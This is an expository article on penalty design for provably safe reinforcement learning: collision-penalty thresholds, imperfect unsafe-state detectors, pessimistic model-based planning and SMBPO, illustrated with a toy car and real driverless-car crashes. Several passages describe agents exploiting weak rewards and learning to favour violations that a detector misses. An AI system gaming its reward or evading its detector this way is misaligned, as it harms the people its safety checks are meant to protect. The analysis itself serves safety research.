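# Reward design for provably safe reinforcement learning when unsafe states are detected imperfectly

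## Rewards, unsafe states and detectors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to each step. Researchers have used the method for games, robots and driving software. Some errors can hurt people, and safe reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn without causing harm. One of its simplest tools is a penalty for entering any state that the designer has declared unsafe, set so large that ordinary reward could never make up for it. Existing proofs of how large the penalty must be assume that something recognises the unsafe state, but in practice recognition is imperfect.

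### A car and a pedestrian

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates the problem with a car that has an accelerator and a brake, and a pedestrian in the road ahead. In a version with invented numbers, the road consists of cells, and the car's speed is the number of cells it covers per step, at most 4. At each step the agent raises the speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it unchanged, and the car then moves at the new speed. The pedestrian does not move, and a collision occurs when the car reaches the pedestrian's cell.

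The standard formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here, the car's speed and its gap to the pedestrian), a set of actions, a rule giving the next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In this example, the car's reward is its speed and γ is 0.9.

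A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its discounted return is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and the Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Q\* is the Q-function of the best possible policy. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest Q\*, so to rule out an action, a penalty must push its Q\* below that of some alternative.

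On the toy road, the violations are the collision states, which the designer can list in advance. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions from it ends in one. For example, at speed 4 with a gap of 6, the car hits the pedestrian even under full braking, because it still moves forward by 3 cells, then 2, then 1. A safe state is neither a violation nor irrecoverable.

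| Speed | Cells covered under full braking | Irrecoverable gaps | Most steps left before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 3 |

Thomas and colleagues ask the designer to specify only the violations, because working out the irrecoverable states requires knowing how the car moves. They assume, however, that a violation follows an irrecoverable state fairly soon. This holds for the car because a car at rest is out of danger, so a car in an irrecoverable state must reach a violation within the time it would take to stop.

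Suppose the car is at speed 4 with a gap of 10, which is safe. Keeping its speed is a mistake, because it reduces the gap to 6 and leads to a collision by the fourth step at the latest, counting the mistaken action as the first, so the detection horizon, H, is 4. An agent that looks only three steps ahead can plan to keep its speed and then brake twice, and it finds nothing wrong because the plan ends one cell short of the pedestrian. If it looks four steps ahead, it finds that every plan that starts by keeping speed ends in a collision.

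Something close to this happened in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, reports that a driverless Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when a nine-year-old came out quickly between two vehicles in a queue. The car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and hit her at less than 6 mph. If so, the car detected her correctly and promptly, but the state was already irrecoverable. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the car had shown appropriate caution so near a school. The question is, in effect, whether the mistake was the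 speed, which was chosen before there was any child to detect. The toy car doesn't have this difficulty because its state includes the pedestrian from the start.

### The price of a collision

Now let a collision end the drive, and let the agent receive −C at every step from then on. Over an endless future this adds up to −C/(1−γ), or ten times C when γ is 0.9. Take C = 0.1 and start again at speed 4 with a gap of 10:

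- Keep the speed and collide: 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 − 0.729 × 1 = 10.11
- Brake in time: 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 1 = 8.05

The collision pays better. An agent that ran the pedestrian over would have made no error by the standard its designer had set.

Raising C to 0.4 rules out this plan by lowering its return to 7.92, but the car can still get 8.42 by slowing to 3, holding that speed until it is one cell away, and accelerating into the pedestrian on the fourth step. At C = 1, both plans return far less than 8.05, and Q\* for keeping the speed drops to 3.95. The designer wants a value of C that rules out every such plan from every safe state, without having to check the plans one by one. Such a value exists and depends on the range of the rewards, γ and H. It grows with H because later penalties are discounted more.

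Published designs have missed by wide margins. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took nine reward functions from research on driving and compared two outcomes, leaving discounting aside: a drive that crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. They then calculated how much risk each function would tolerate, by looking for the probability p at which staying parked is exactly as good as a gamble that ends in arrival with probability p and in a crash otherwise. None of the nine demanded safer driving than the authors' rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17. The most cautious would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where a taste for risk is forgivable.)

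One reason is that people mostly set these numbers by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual collision penalty as a manually defined constant, and finds no industry standard that defines safety in a form a reward function could use. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues about their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. A light penalty also has a practical advantage, because a heavy one can teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, which seems better than keeping it low permanently.

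Instead of choosing a penalty for unsafe states, a designer can set a limit on how often they occur. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost does not exceed a limit d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the common way of solving it. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, while the algorithm raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The penalty weight λ is therefore still there, but the algorithm sets it instead of the designer. Because the limit applies to an expectation, it allows occasional violations unless d is zero. To require that no violations ever occur, the survey mentions adding a failure state that the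 agent cannot leave, with a heavy penalty attached, which is the construction used for the car. Both methods need something that recognises a collision before they can assign the cost or penalty.

### What "provably safe" means

Penalties guarantee that an optimal policy starting in a safe state takes only safe actions, provided that every violation brings the penalty, H is an upper bound, the rewards stay within known limits and C is large enough.

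This claim is about the optimal policy, but an agent in training has only estimates of Q\*, which are poor at first and improve partly through accidents. When Thomas and colleagues trained simulated robots to run without falling over, their penalised agent had far fewer violations than most rival methods but still had some.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) use "provably safe" more strictly, for methods with hard safety guarantees both during and after training. These methods check each action before the agent takes it, and allow it only if every state it could lead to is safe and leaves a safe way to continue. The check may reject harmless actions, but it needs a model that covers everything the real system might do so that it never accepts a dangerous one. Krasowski and colleagues class safety terms in the reward as "soft constraints", which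 come without formal guarantees. They point out that an agent may exploit a badly written reward, and that even a correct reward does not protect a trained policy in states unlike those it trained on. Neither objection contradicts the theorems, which assume that the reward is written as intended and that the trained policy is optimal.

### Where detection can fail

A detector is anything that labels states, actions or outputs as unsafe, whether a hand-written rule, a trained classifier or a person. It can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Its detection rate, q, is the probability that it flags a violation. Detectors with the same q can have quite different problems.

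Several detection and prediction errors occurred together in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck a woman crossing the road on foot, as NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records. She died. Smart Cities Dive reports that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its classification of her kept changing. The software also failed to predict her path because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely.

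Labels go wrong partly because people disagree about what is unsafe. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, observe that safety classifiers for language models apply the policy they learned in training, which may differ from the deployer's, and that they perform worse as the traffic changes. Even with an agreed definition, designers have to balance missed unsafe states against false alarms. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 5,792 labelled samples with an adjustable weight on misses. At a weight of 6.92, the classifier had no misses but more false alarms, and the absence of misses holds only for the training samples. Some designers openly accept more false alarms. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes the rule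 that separates safe from unsafe, with instructions to flag 10% to 30% of the safe samples as well.

Labelling collisions correctly doesn't identify the earlier states from which a collision can no longer be avoided. The agent needs a forecast to detect those. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether the agent could still avoid violations after taking an action. On three simulated tasks, the network had classified as safe between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. Some of these may not be forecasting errors, because the agent may still have been able to avoid the violation at that step and only later acted badly. Forecasts also tend to become less accurate the further ahead they extend, since each predicted state is the input for the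 next prediction. A lorry takes longer to stop than a bicycle, so it needs a longer forecast, which tends to be less reliable.

Warnings of danger can also come too late. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart hands control to a separate safety policy when it nears danger. Every failure on this task occurred after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. When a human supervisor stops a robot, the signal marks the moment of the violation, but the mistake may have happened many steps earlier. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) try to locate the mistake by training a model to predict, from the episode so far, whether a stop is coming, and penalizing each step for the rise in the prediction. In simulated highway driving, they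 shifted the stop signals by up to 15 steps and, in a separate test, reversed the safety label on 20% of the episodes. Violations rose less with their method than with the two alternatives they tried. They acknowledge that the model finds steps correlated with violations, which may not be the steps that cause them.

The remaining problem arises only when the agent trains on the flags. When the detector misses a violation, the agent keeps the reward from it and receives no penalty, so training pushes the agent towards violations that the detector misses. The miss rate measured under the old policy may then be far too low for the new one. Knox and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Even without this incentive, a change of policy takes the agent into states on which nobody has tested the detector. *Learning Robot Safety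 from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares several ways of changing a robot's policy in response to a warning system. Steering the robot back towards recorded safe behaviour brought the error rate roughly to its target. With the other methods, a stricter warning threshold hardly reduced the errors, probably because the robot was now visiting different states and choosing different actions.

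## How large the penalty must be when violations are always recognised

If the detector never errs, the required penalty can be calculated. Thomas and colleagues do this for a deterministic Markov decision process, where the current state and action determine the next state. They assume that every reward lies between two known numbers, r_min and r_max, and that the designer can label every violation correctly. They make precise the assumption that irrecoverable states soon end in a violation by requiring a number H\* such that, from any irrecoverable state, a violation follows within H\* steps whatever the agent does.

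H\* starts at the irrecoverable state, whereas the detection horizon H also includes the mistaken action that led there. For the car approaching the pedestrian, H\* is 3 and H is 4.

When the number of states is finite, H\* always exists. An agent that survived for more steps than there are irrecoverable states would have to visit one of them twice. It could then repeat that loop forever without a violation, so the state would not be irrecoverable. The car has ten irrecoverable combinations of speed and gap, so this argument shows that H\* is at most 10 without using the braking distances. Thomas and colleagues are interested in robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. The loop argument fails there, and some such systems have no finite H\*, so its existence has to be assumed.

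### Trapping the agent in the violation

Thomas and colleagues change the rewards and transitions of the original process only at violations. Once the agent enters a violation, it stays there whatever it does and receives −C at each step instead of the ordinary reward. An irrecoverable state still gives its ordinary reward, which may be high. For example, the car receives a reward of 4 per step while driving at full speed toward a collision it can no longer avoid.

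A program can end the episode at the violation and use the total, −C/(1−γ), as the violation's value, instead of simulating the endless stay. Thomas and colleagues do this in their algorithm. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, end an episode at a failure with a single reward of −1/(1−γ), the same discounted total as a reward of −1 at every step forever.

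### Deriving the threshold

C must be large enough that, in every safe state, every unsafe action has a lower Q\* than every safe one. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state. Thomas and colleagues find such a value by comparing the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one.

Take the unsafe action first. Suppose the agent collects k ordinary rewards before the payments of −C begin. None of those rewards exceeds r_max, so the return is at most

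r_max × (1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) − C × (γ^k + γ^(k+1) + …).

Both brackets are geometric series. The first adds up to (1 − γ^k)/(1−γ) and the second to γ^k/(1−γ), which gives

[r_max × (1 − γ^k) − C × γ^k] / (1−γ), or equally [r_max − (r_max + C) × γ^k] / (1−γ).

The second form shows that the return rises with k as long as r_max + C is positive, because a later crash leaves more time to collect rewards and discounts the penalty more. The bound therefore has to use the largest possible k, and Thomas and colleagues set k = H\*.

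A safe action leads to a safe state, from which the agent can always keep avoiding violations. If it does, it receives at least r_min per step, or r_min/(1−γ) in total. Q\* for a safe action is the return when the agent acts optimally afterwards, so it cannot be lower than this.

It is enough, then, for the first bound to lie below the second. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears on both sides and cancels:

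r_max × (1 − γ^H\*) − C × γ^H\* < r_min.

Moving the terms without C to one side and dividing by γ^H\* gives the condition in Lemma 3.1:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H\* − r_max.

Any C that satisfies this also makes r_max + C positive, which is required for the argument about the latest crash. An optimal policy that starts in a safe state therefore picks a safe action, which takes it to another safe state. The same comparison holds there and in every later state, so the policy always stays in safe states.

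The condition is easier to read after adding r_min to both sides:

C + r_min > (r_max − r_min) × (1/γ^H\* − 1).

The left side is the distance between the worst ordinary reward and the reward for being in a violation. The right side depends only on the range of the rewards, the discount factor and the horizon. Adding a constant to every ordinary reward therefore shifts the threshold by the same constant, which is why a penalty that works in one task can fail badly in another. If rewards run from 1 to 2, the threshold for γ = 0.99 and H\* = 10 is negative, and ending the episode at a crash with no penalty is enough. If they run from −1 to 0, C must exceed 1.106. Ending the episode without a penalty would then be a mistake, because an agent that loses something at every step can stop its losses by crashing.

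The trap also reduces the penalty needed, because the agent loses all its later rewards. If the agent instead received a one-off penalty on top of its ordinary rewards and then carried on, by the same reasoning the penalty would have to exceed (r_max − r_min)/[γ^H\* × (1−γ)]. For rewards between 0 and 1, that comes to 110.6, compared with a total of 10.6 with the trap. The difference of 100 is what an agent earning the top reward forever would lose by entering the trap.

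### The numbers, and why they grow exponentially

For rewards between 0 and 1, the condition reduces to C > 1/γ^H\* − 1. With γ = 0.99 it gives these thresholds:

| H\* | C per step | Total at the violation, C/(1−γ) | The same total discounted to the time of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 | 63.4 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 | 99.3 |

As the horizon grows fifty-fold, from 10 steps to 500, the required penalty grows about 1,400-fold. The last column shows that the temptation itself explains little of this increase. After the mistake, an agent can earn at most 1 per step until the crash, and the discounted sum of those rewards can never exceed 100, however long the crash takes. Most of the increase comes from discounting the penalty, which arrives H\* steps after the mistake and has its present value multiplied by 0.99 for each step of delay. A penalty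 imposed 500 steps later has less than 1% of its weight when the agent makes the decision, so it must be about 150 times as large as an immediate penalty to have the same effect.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) write the discount factor as γ = e^(−1/τ), where τ measures how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Then 1/γ^H\* equals e^(H\*/τ), which depends only on the ratio of the horizon to τ. For γ = 0.99, τ is about 99.5 steps, and 1/γ^H\* doubles every 69 steps. When the horizon is much shorter than τ, the threshold grows almost linearly. At 10 steps it is 0.106, slightly more than 10 times 0.01.

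A designer can also raise the threshold sharply by accident. Suppose a lorry can be up to 5 seconds from a collision when the collision becomes unavoidable. If its controller makes ten decisions a second and γ is 0.99, H\* is 50 and C must exceed 0.65. If an engineer raises the rate to a hundred decisions a second without changing γ, H\* becomes 500 and C must exceed 151, although the danger is the same. Raising γ to about 0.999, so that the agent looks equally far ahead in seconds, brings the threshold back to 0.65.

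Without discounting, the sufficient penalty grows linearly with the horizon. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies undiscounted tasks in which the agent must eventually reach a final state, safe or unsafe. If the task is deterministic and a safe goal is reachable, a sufficient one-off penalty for an unsafe final state is just over the range of the rewards times D, the longest time that any policy that finishes can take. For rewards with a range of 1 and a D of 500, the penalty is just over 500, whereas the discounted total was 15,120. (D covers the whole episode and H\* only the last part, once a violation is unavoidable, so D may well be larger for the same task.) The total in Lemma 3.1 approaches the same linear growth as γ approaches 1, and is about 513 at γ = 0.9999 and H\* = 500.

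Narrowing the range of the rewards also reduces the penalty required. Eisele and colleagues train one policy to pursue the task and another to act as a safety filter, which replaces the first policy's action when it evaluates the action as too dangerous. The filter's reward is 1 for every step on which the system stays safe, so r_max and r_min are equal. The fraction in Lemma 3.1 is therefore zero, and the exponential term vanishes. C then only has to exceed −1, whatever the horizon, and theirs is 1. The comparison is loose, since their systems are noisy and their training objective also favours filters that interfere less, but an agent rewarded only for staying safe still gains nothing from a violation.

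A designer who cannot work out the threshold could choose an enormous C, which Lemma 3.1 permits, but this can make training harder. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that learning took longer with larger penalties in a small grid world with a pool of lava.

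### A missing step

The exponent in Lemma 3.1 appears too small by one. Thomas and colleagues write in their proof that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state in at most H\* steps. But their assumption bounds the number of steps from the irrecoverable state, and the agent needs one step to get there.

Number the steps from 0. At step 0 the agent takes the unsafe action in a safe state and receives an ordinary reward. At step 1 it is in an irrecoverable state. By assumption it reaches a violation at most H\* steps after that, so at step H\* + 1. The payments of −C start with the first action taken from the violation. The agent has by then collected ordinary rewards at steps 0 to H\*, which makes H\* + 1 of them, and the condition should be

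C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^(H\*+1) − r_max.

The exponent should be the detection horizon H. At γ = 0.99, this correction raises the threshold from 0.106 to 0.117 when H\* = 10, from 1.73 to 1.76 when H\* = 100, and from 151 to 153 when H\* = 500.

The error is small but real, as an artificial example shows. Suppose the safe action earns 0 at every step, while the unsafe action earns 1 at once and 1 at each of the ten irrecoverable steps that follow. With γ = 0.99 and C = 0.106, just above the published threshold, the unsafe action returns 0.98 and the safe one 0, so the optimal policy takes the unsafe action. At C = 0.117 the unsafe return drops just below zero. The same problem arises for any horizon. At exactly the published threshold, the unsafe action's return can still exceed that of safe behaviour by one step's full range of reward.

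The conference version by Thomas and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) has the same formula and proof. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) repeats both the exponent H\* and the phrase about at most H\* steps, but its reward function gives −C on the step that leads into the unsafe state. The penalty therefore arrives one step sooner, the agent collects only H\* ordinary rewards, and the exponent H\* is correct. Either repair works. In practice H\* is unknown, and Thomas and colleagues advise choosing a planning horizon above it, which corrects for the error even if the horizon exceeds H\* by only one step.

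On the toy road the difference is harmless, because both thresholds exceed the penalty needed. Rewards run from 0 to 4 and γ is 0.9, so the published exponent gives a threshold of 1.49 and the corrected one gives 2.10. Checking every safe state shows that a penalty of about 0.51 is enough. The hardest case is a speed of 4 with a gap of 9, where braking in time gives a return of 7.15 and driving straight on gives 10.84 − 7.29 × C. Lemma 3.1 gives a higher threshold because it compares driving at top speed until the crash with standing still forever. No state of the road offers exactly that choice, but a designer who doesn't know how the car moves cannot rule such a state out.

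### What the lemma takes for granted

Several premises have nothing to do with detection:

- The dynamics are deterministic. With chance involved, even good behaviour may carry some risk of paying −C, and the comparison needs new bounds (Thomas and colleagues outline some).
- The designer knows r_min and r_max. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, so C can be too small until the agent has met the extremes.
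- H\* exists, and the designer has not underestimated it. Someone who planned for 10 steps when the truth was 100 would set C at about a sixteenth of what it should be.
- The agent starts in a safe state. From an irrecoverable one, no penalty can help.
- The agent follows an optimal policy. To compute one exactly, it would need to know the true dynamics, which is why Thomas and colleagues go on to a version for learned models.

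Optimality is the premise that trained agents most obviously fail to meet. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained penalised agents on two simulated tasks in which the route deliberately leaves the safe region, so an agent cannot follow it fully and stay safe. They tried a low and a high penalty on each task, with ten training runs for each penalty and 1,000 test episodes per run. In the first task, a simple wheeled vehicle had to keep to its lane. It stayed safe in 1.8% of episodes with the low penalty and in all of them with the high one. In the second, a quadrotor drone had to fly a loop under a ceiling. It stayed safe in 47.3% of episodes with the low penalty and 99.9% with the high one.

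The size of the penalty matters a great deal, and a large one can prevent most violations by a trained network. Even with the high penalty, though, a few of the drone's flights broke through the ceiling, by 4 millimetres at worst. The penalty may still have been below the threshold for this task, whose rewards are negative tracking errors with no obvious lower limit, or training may have stopped short of the optimum. With the low penalty, the drone's ten training runs varied so much that the 95% interval for the typical share of safe flights stretched from 7.2% to 89.7%, even though all ten had the same reward and therefore the same optimal policies. The high penalty also made the vehicle less accurate, with a typical sideways error of 1.11 metres, compared with 0.53 metres under the low penalty. Yun and colleagues got an error of 0.53 metres and no violations from a method that checks each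 action against a known model of the vehicle.

The remaining premises all concern the detector:

- The designer's list of violations contains everything that ought to be on it.
- Every violation on the list starts the payments of −C, at once and for good.
- Nothing else starts them.

This list doesn't include irrecoverable states. The agent doesn't need a warning when it enters one, because Q\* propagates the penalty back from the violation to the action that made it unavoidable. Recognising the collision is therefore enough for an optimal agent, which can predict the collision from its knowledge of the dynamics.

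A reliable but slow detector raises the penalty threshold by a limited amount. If it flags every violation d steps late, and the agent cannot prevent the flag in the meantime, the delay adds to the horizon and the exponent becomes H\* + 1 + d. With H\* = 10, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a delay of 20 steps raises the threshold from 0.117 to 0.37.

If the detector never flags a particular kind of crash, raising C has no effect on the return from that crash, because C enters the first bound only through the penalties that follow a violation, and those never start. False alarms undermine the other bound, which guarantees that safe behaviour has a return of at least r_min/(1−γ). That guarantee holds only if a safe agent never receives −C. If the detector can flag a safe state, a larger C lowers the value of safe actions too.

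## Predicting violations with a learned model

The optimal agent of Lemma 3.1 foresees collisions because it knows the dynamics exactly. A real agent must learn them from experience, and some of what it learns will be wrong. Thomas and colleagues therefore extend their result to an agent that plans with a learned model, provided the model's predictions are broad enough to include what actually happens.

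### Planning for the worst prediction

Their model predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one. It is calibrated if, for every state and every action, the set contains the true next state. A model that always predicted the set of all states would be calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't make a model useful.

The usual way to compute Q\* is to start from any guess and keep applying an update called the Bellman operator. It replaces Q(s, a) with the reward plus γ times the highest Q available in the next state. Thomas and colleagues put the worst predicted state in place of the true one, and call the result the "Bellmin" operator:

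new Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min over s′ in T̂(s, a) of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

T̂(s, a) is the predicted set, and r includes the rewards of −C that follow a violation. The formula takes a minimum over states because the agent cannot choose its next state, and a maximum over actions because the agent chooses its next action after seeing that state.

Repeating the update converges to the same function from any initial guess. If two guesses differ by at most ε anywhere, their maxima over actions also differ by at most ε, and so do the minima over states. Multiplying by γ then shrinks the difference to at most γε. The function they converge to, called the fixed point, gives each action its pessimistic value.

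If the model is calibrated, the pessimistic value is never higher than the true value. The predicted set includes the true next state, so the minimum over the set cannot exceed the value at the true next state. Starting from the same guess for Q, a Bellmin update therefore never gives a higher value than a Bellman update. Raising Q anywhere never lowers the result of either update, so this ordering holds after every further round.

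Suppose the agent's model of the toy road allows for ice, so the car may slide one cell too far on any step in which it moves. The real road is dry, so the model is calibrated but too cautious. Let C be 2.2, just above the corrected threshold of 2.10. At speed 4 with a gap of 10, braking has a true value of 8.05. In the model, the car covers at most 9 cells under full braking, even if it slides on every step, and the pessimistic value of braking is 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61. With a gap of 9, sliding on every step causes a collision, so every action has a negative pessimistic value, although the real car needs only 6 cells to stop.

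### One safe decision at a time

By Theorem 3.1, a policy that always picks the action with the highest pessimistic value picks a safe action in any state where some action has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1−γ).

When C is above the threshold, every unsafe action has a true value below r_min/(1−γ), and its pessimistic value is no higher than its true value. Any action whose pessimistic value reaches r_min/(1−γ) is therefore safe, so if such an action exists, the one with the highest pessimistic value is safe. The proof reuses the bound from Lemma 3.1, so it needs the same correction to the exponent. On the icy model of the toy road, where r_min is 0, the theorem covers speed 4 with a gap of 10 but not with gaps of 7, 8 or 9, which are also safe.

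The agent can check the condition itself, since it computes the pessimistic values anyway. It cannot check whether the model is calibrated.

Thomas and colleagues think it plausible that the condition holds in states the agent has already visited, but they expect it to fail far from the data. A model that has seen nothing similar must predict a very large set to be sure of including the true outcome, and the worst member of a large set is usually bad. When the condition fails, the theorem doesn't apply. The policy still picks the action with the highest pessimistic value, but that action may be unsafe.

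The condition can also hold at the start of a route and fail further along. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, γ is 0.99 and C is 0.12. An agent walks along a corridor for 50 steps, earning 1 at each, and comes to two doors. The left door earns 0 and is safe, but the model's predictions still allow for a violation behind it. The right door earns 1 and leads straight to a violation. At the start of the corridor the pessimistic value is about 33, far above the required 0, because the violation is distant. At the doors it is −11.9 for the left and −10.9 for the right, so the agent takes the right door. Each step along the corridor was safe, as the theorem guarantees, but the agent still ended in a violation it could have avoided. A larger C would not change its choice of door, though a large enough C would make the condition fail from the start.

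One remedy is to keep the agent where its model is reliable. Eisele and colleagues train several models on the same data and treat strong disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Their safety filter receives the same penalty for entering an uncertain region as for an actual failure. As the agent gathers data, the models agree over a larger region and the filter allows more actions. The designer supplies only a definition of failure and some initial data. On a pole-balancing task, the agent failed at most once per training run. On that task and a simulated two-legged walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods they compared it with. However, the region of agreement grew less for the walker, and its returns stagnated. The protection also depends on the models being right where they agree.

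### From the theorem to SMBPO

Thomas and colleagues turned their framework into a program called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, or SMBPO. It works as follows:

1. Act at random for a while and store what happens.
2. Run the current policy for one episode and store that too.
3. Retrain an ensemble of neural networks on all the stored data. Each network predicts the next state and reward as a mean and a variance.
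4. Recompute C from the highest and lowest rewards so far.
5. Pick stored states and imagine the next 10 steps from each under the current policy, using a randomly chosen network for each step.
6. Update the Q-function and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined steps, giving every violation the value −C/(1−γ). Then return to step 2.

Most of the violations the agent learns from can therefore occur only in the model's predictions. The designer's rule has to label these too, which is easy if the state includes the robot's posture. A detector that uses camera images would have to judge images that a network generated.

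Starting from stored states and stopping after 10 steps limits the accumulation of prediction errors.

When the networks disagree, the theorem uses the worst case, but SMBPO trains the Q-function on their average. Thomas and colleagues found that the average worked better, probably because the minimum was too conservative and discouraged exploration. However, if one network in five predicts a crash on the next step, the average counts only a fifth of the loss, whereas the Bellmin operator would count all of it. If that one network is right, the average overestimates the value of the action and no longer gives the lower bound that the proof relies on.

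Restoring the minimum would not be enough to restore the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues suggest using the networks' mean predictions as the predicted set, but when positions and speeds vary continuously, a handful of points will almost never include the exact next state. Even a very accurate ensemble therefore isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense.

There is some evidence that averaging predictions makes an agent less safe. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drew many possible versions of the dynamics and required the policy to respect a cost limit under every one. In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the agent stayed within the limit throughout training and came close to the best possible return. When they imposed the limit only on the mean prediction, the agent broke it in both tasks. On a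 real remote-controlled race car, an agent that used the average of several cost estimates had higher costs during training than one that had to satisfy all of them. Their limit applies to expected cost instead of individual violations, but their results suggest that an agent can plan for bad cases and still learn.

### The robot experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that are rewarded for moving forward and penalized slightly for effort. Falling over is a violation for the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid, and touching the ground with its head is a violation for Cheetah-no-flip. The standard versions of Hopper, Ant and Humanoid give a constant bonus for every step on which the robot stays up. They removed this bonus because it builds safety into the reward. They used a γ of 0.99 and ran each algorithm five times. They tried horizons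 of 5 and 10 steps and kept 10, which worked slightly better. Whether 10 exceeds H\* for these robots is unknown.

Four of the rival methods learn without a model of the dynamics:

- Recovery RL switches to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger.
- Lagrangian relaxation puts a limit on risk and adjusts a penalty weight to enforce it.
- SQRL does the same and also rejects actions that look too risky.
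- RCPO subtracts predicted risk from the reward.

The other two are versions of MBPO, the model-based algorithm on which SMBPO builds. Plain MBPO corresponds to C = 0, which still discourages falling somewhat because a robot that falls earns no further reward. The second version restores the bonus for staying up. A bonus of b on every ordinary step has the same effect on the optimal policy as a penalty of C = b, so this version in effect also penalises falling, by an amount chosen by hand.

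The main results plot return against cumulative violations. SMBPO reached similar or better returns than the four model-free methods with a fraction of their violations. Plain MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but with more violations. The comparison with MBPO is more informative about the penalty, because both agents use the same kind of model. The advantage over the other four could come largely from having a model at all, which lets an agent learn from imagined falls. However, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) reports performance comparable to SMBPO's using a classifier that estimates the risk of each action, without modelling the dynamics.

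When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand instead of by the formula, larger values gave substantially fewer violations but slower learning. Raising C above the threshold would not change the behavior of an optimal agent that knew the dynamics. It may help SMBPO because averaging dilutes the penalty if, for example, only one network in five predicts a crash, and a larger C makes up for some of that dilution.

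The agent cannot avoid falling during training, since it starts by acting at random. This is harmless in a simulator, but one could hardly train a real car this way.

### A policy to fall back on

An agent needs a safe way to act during training, while its model is still poor. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that switches to a cautious, usually mediocre second policy when the learned policy becomes too risky. The setting is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the expected discounted cost of an episode must not exceed a budget d.

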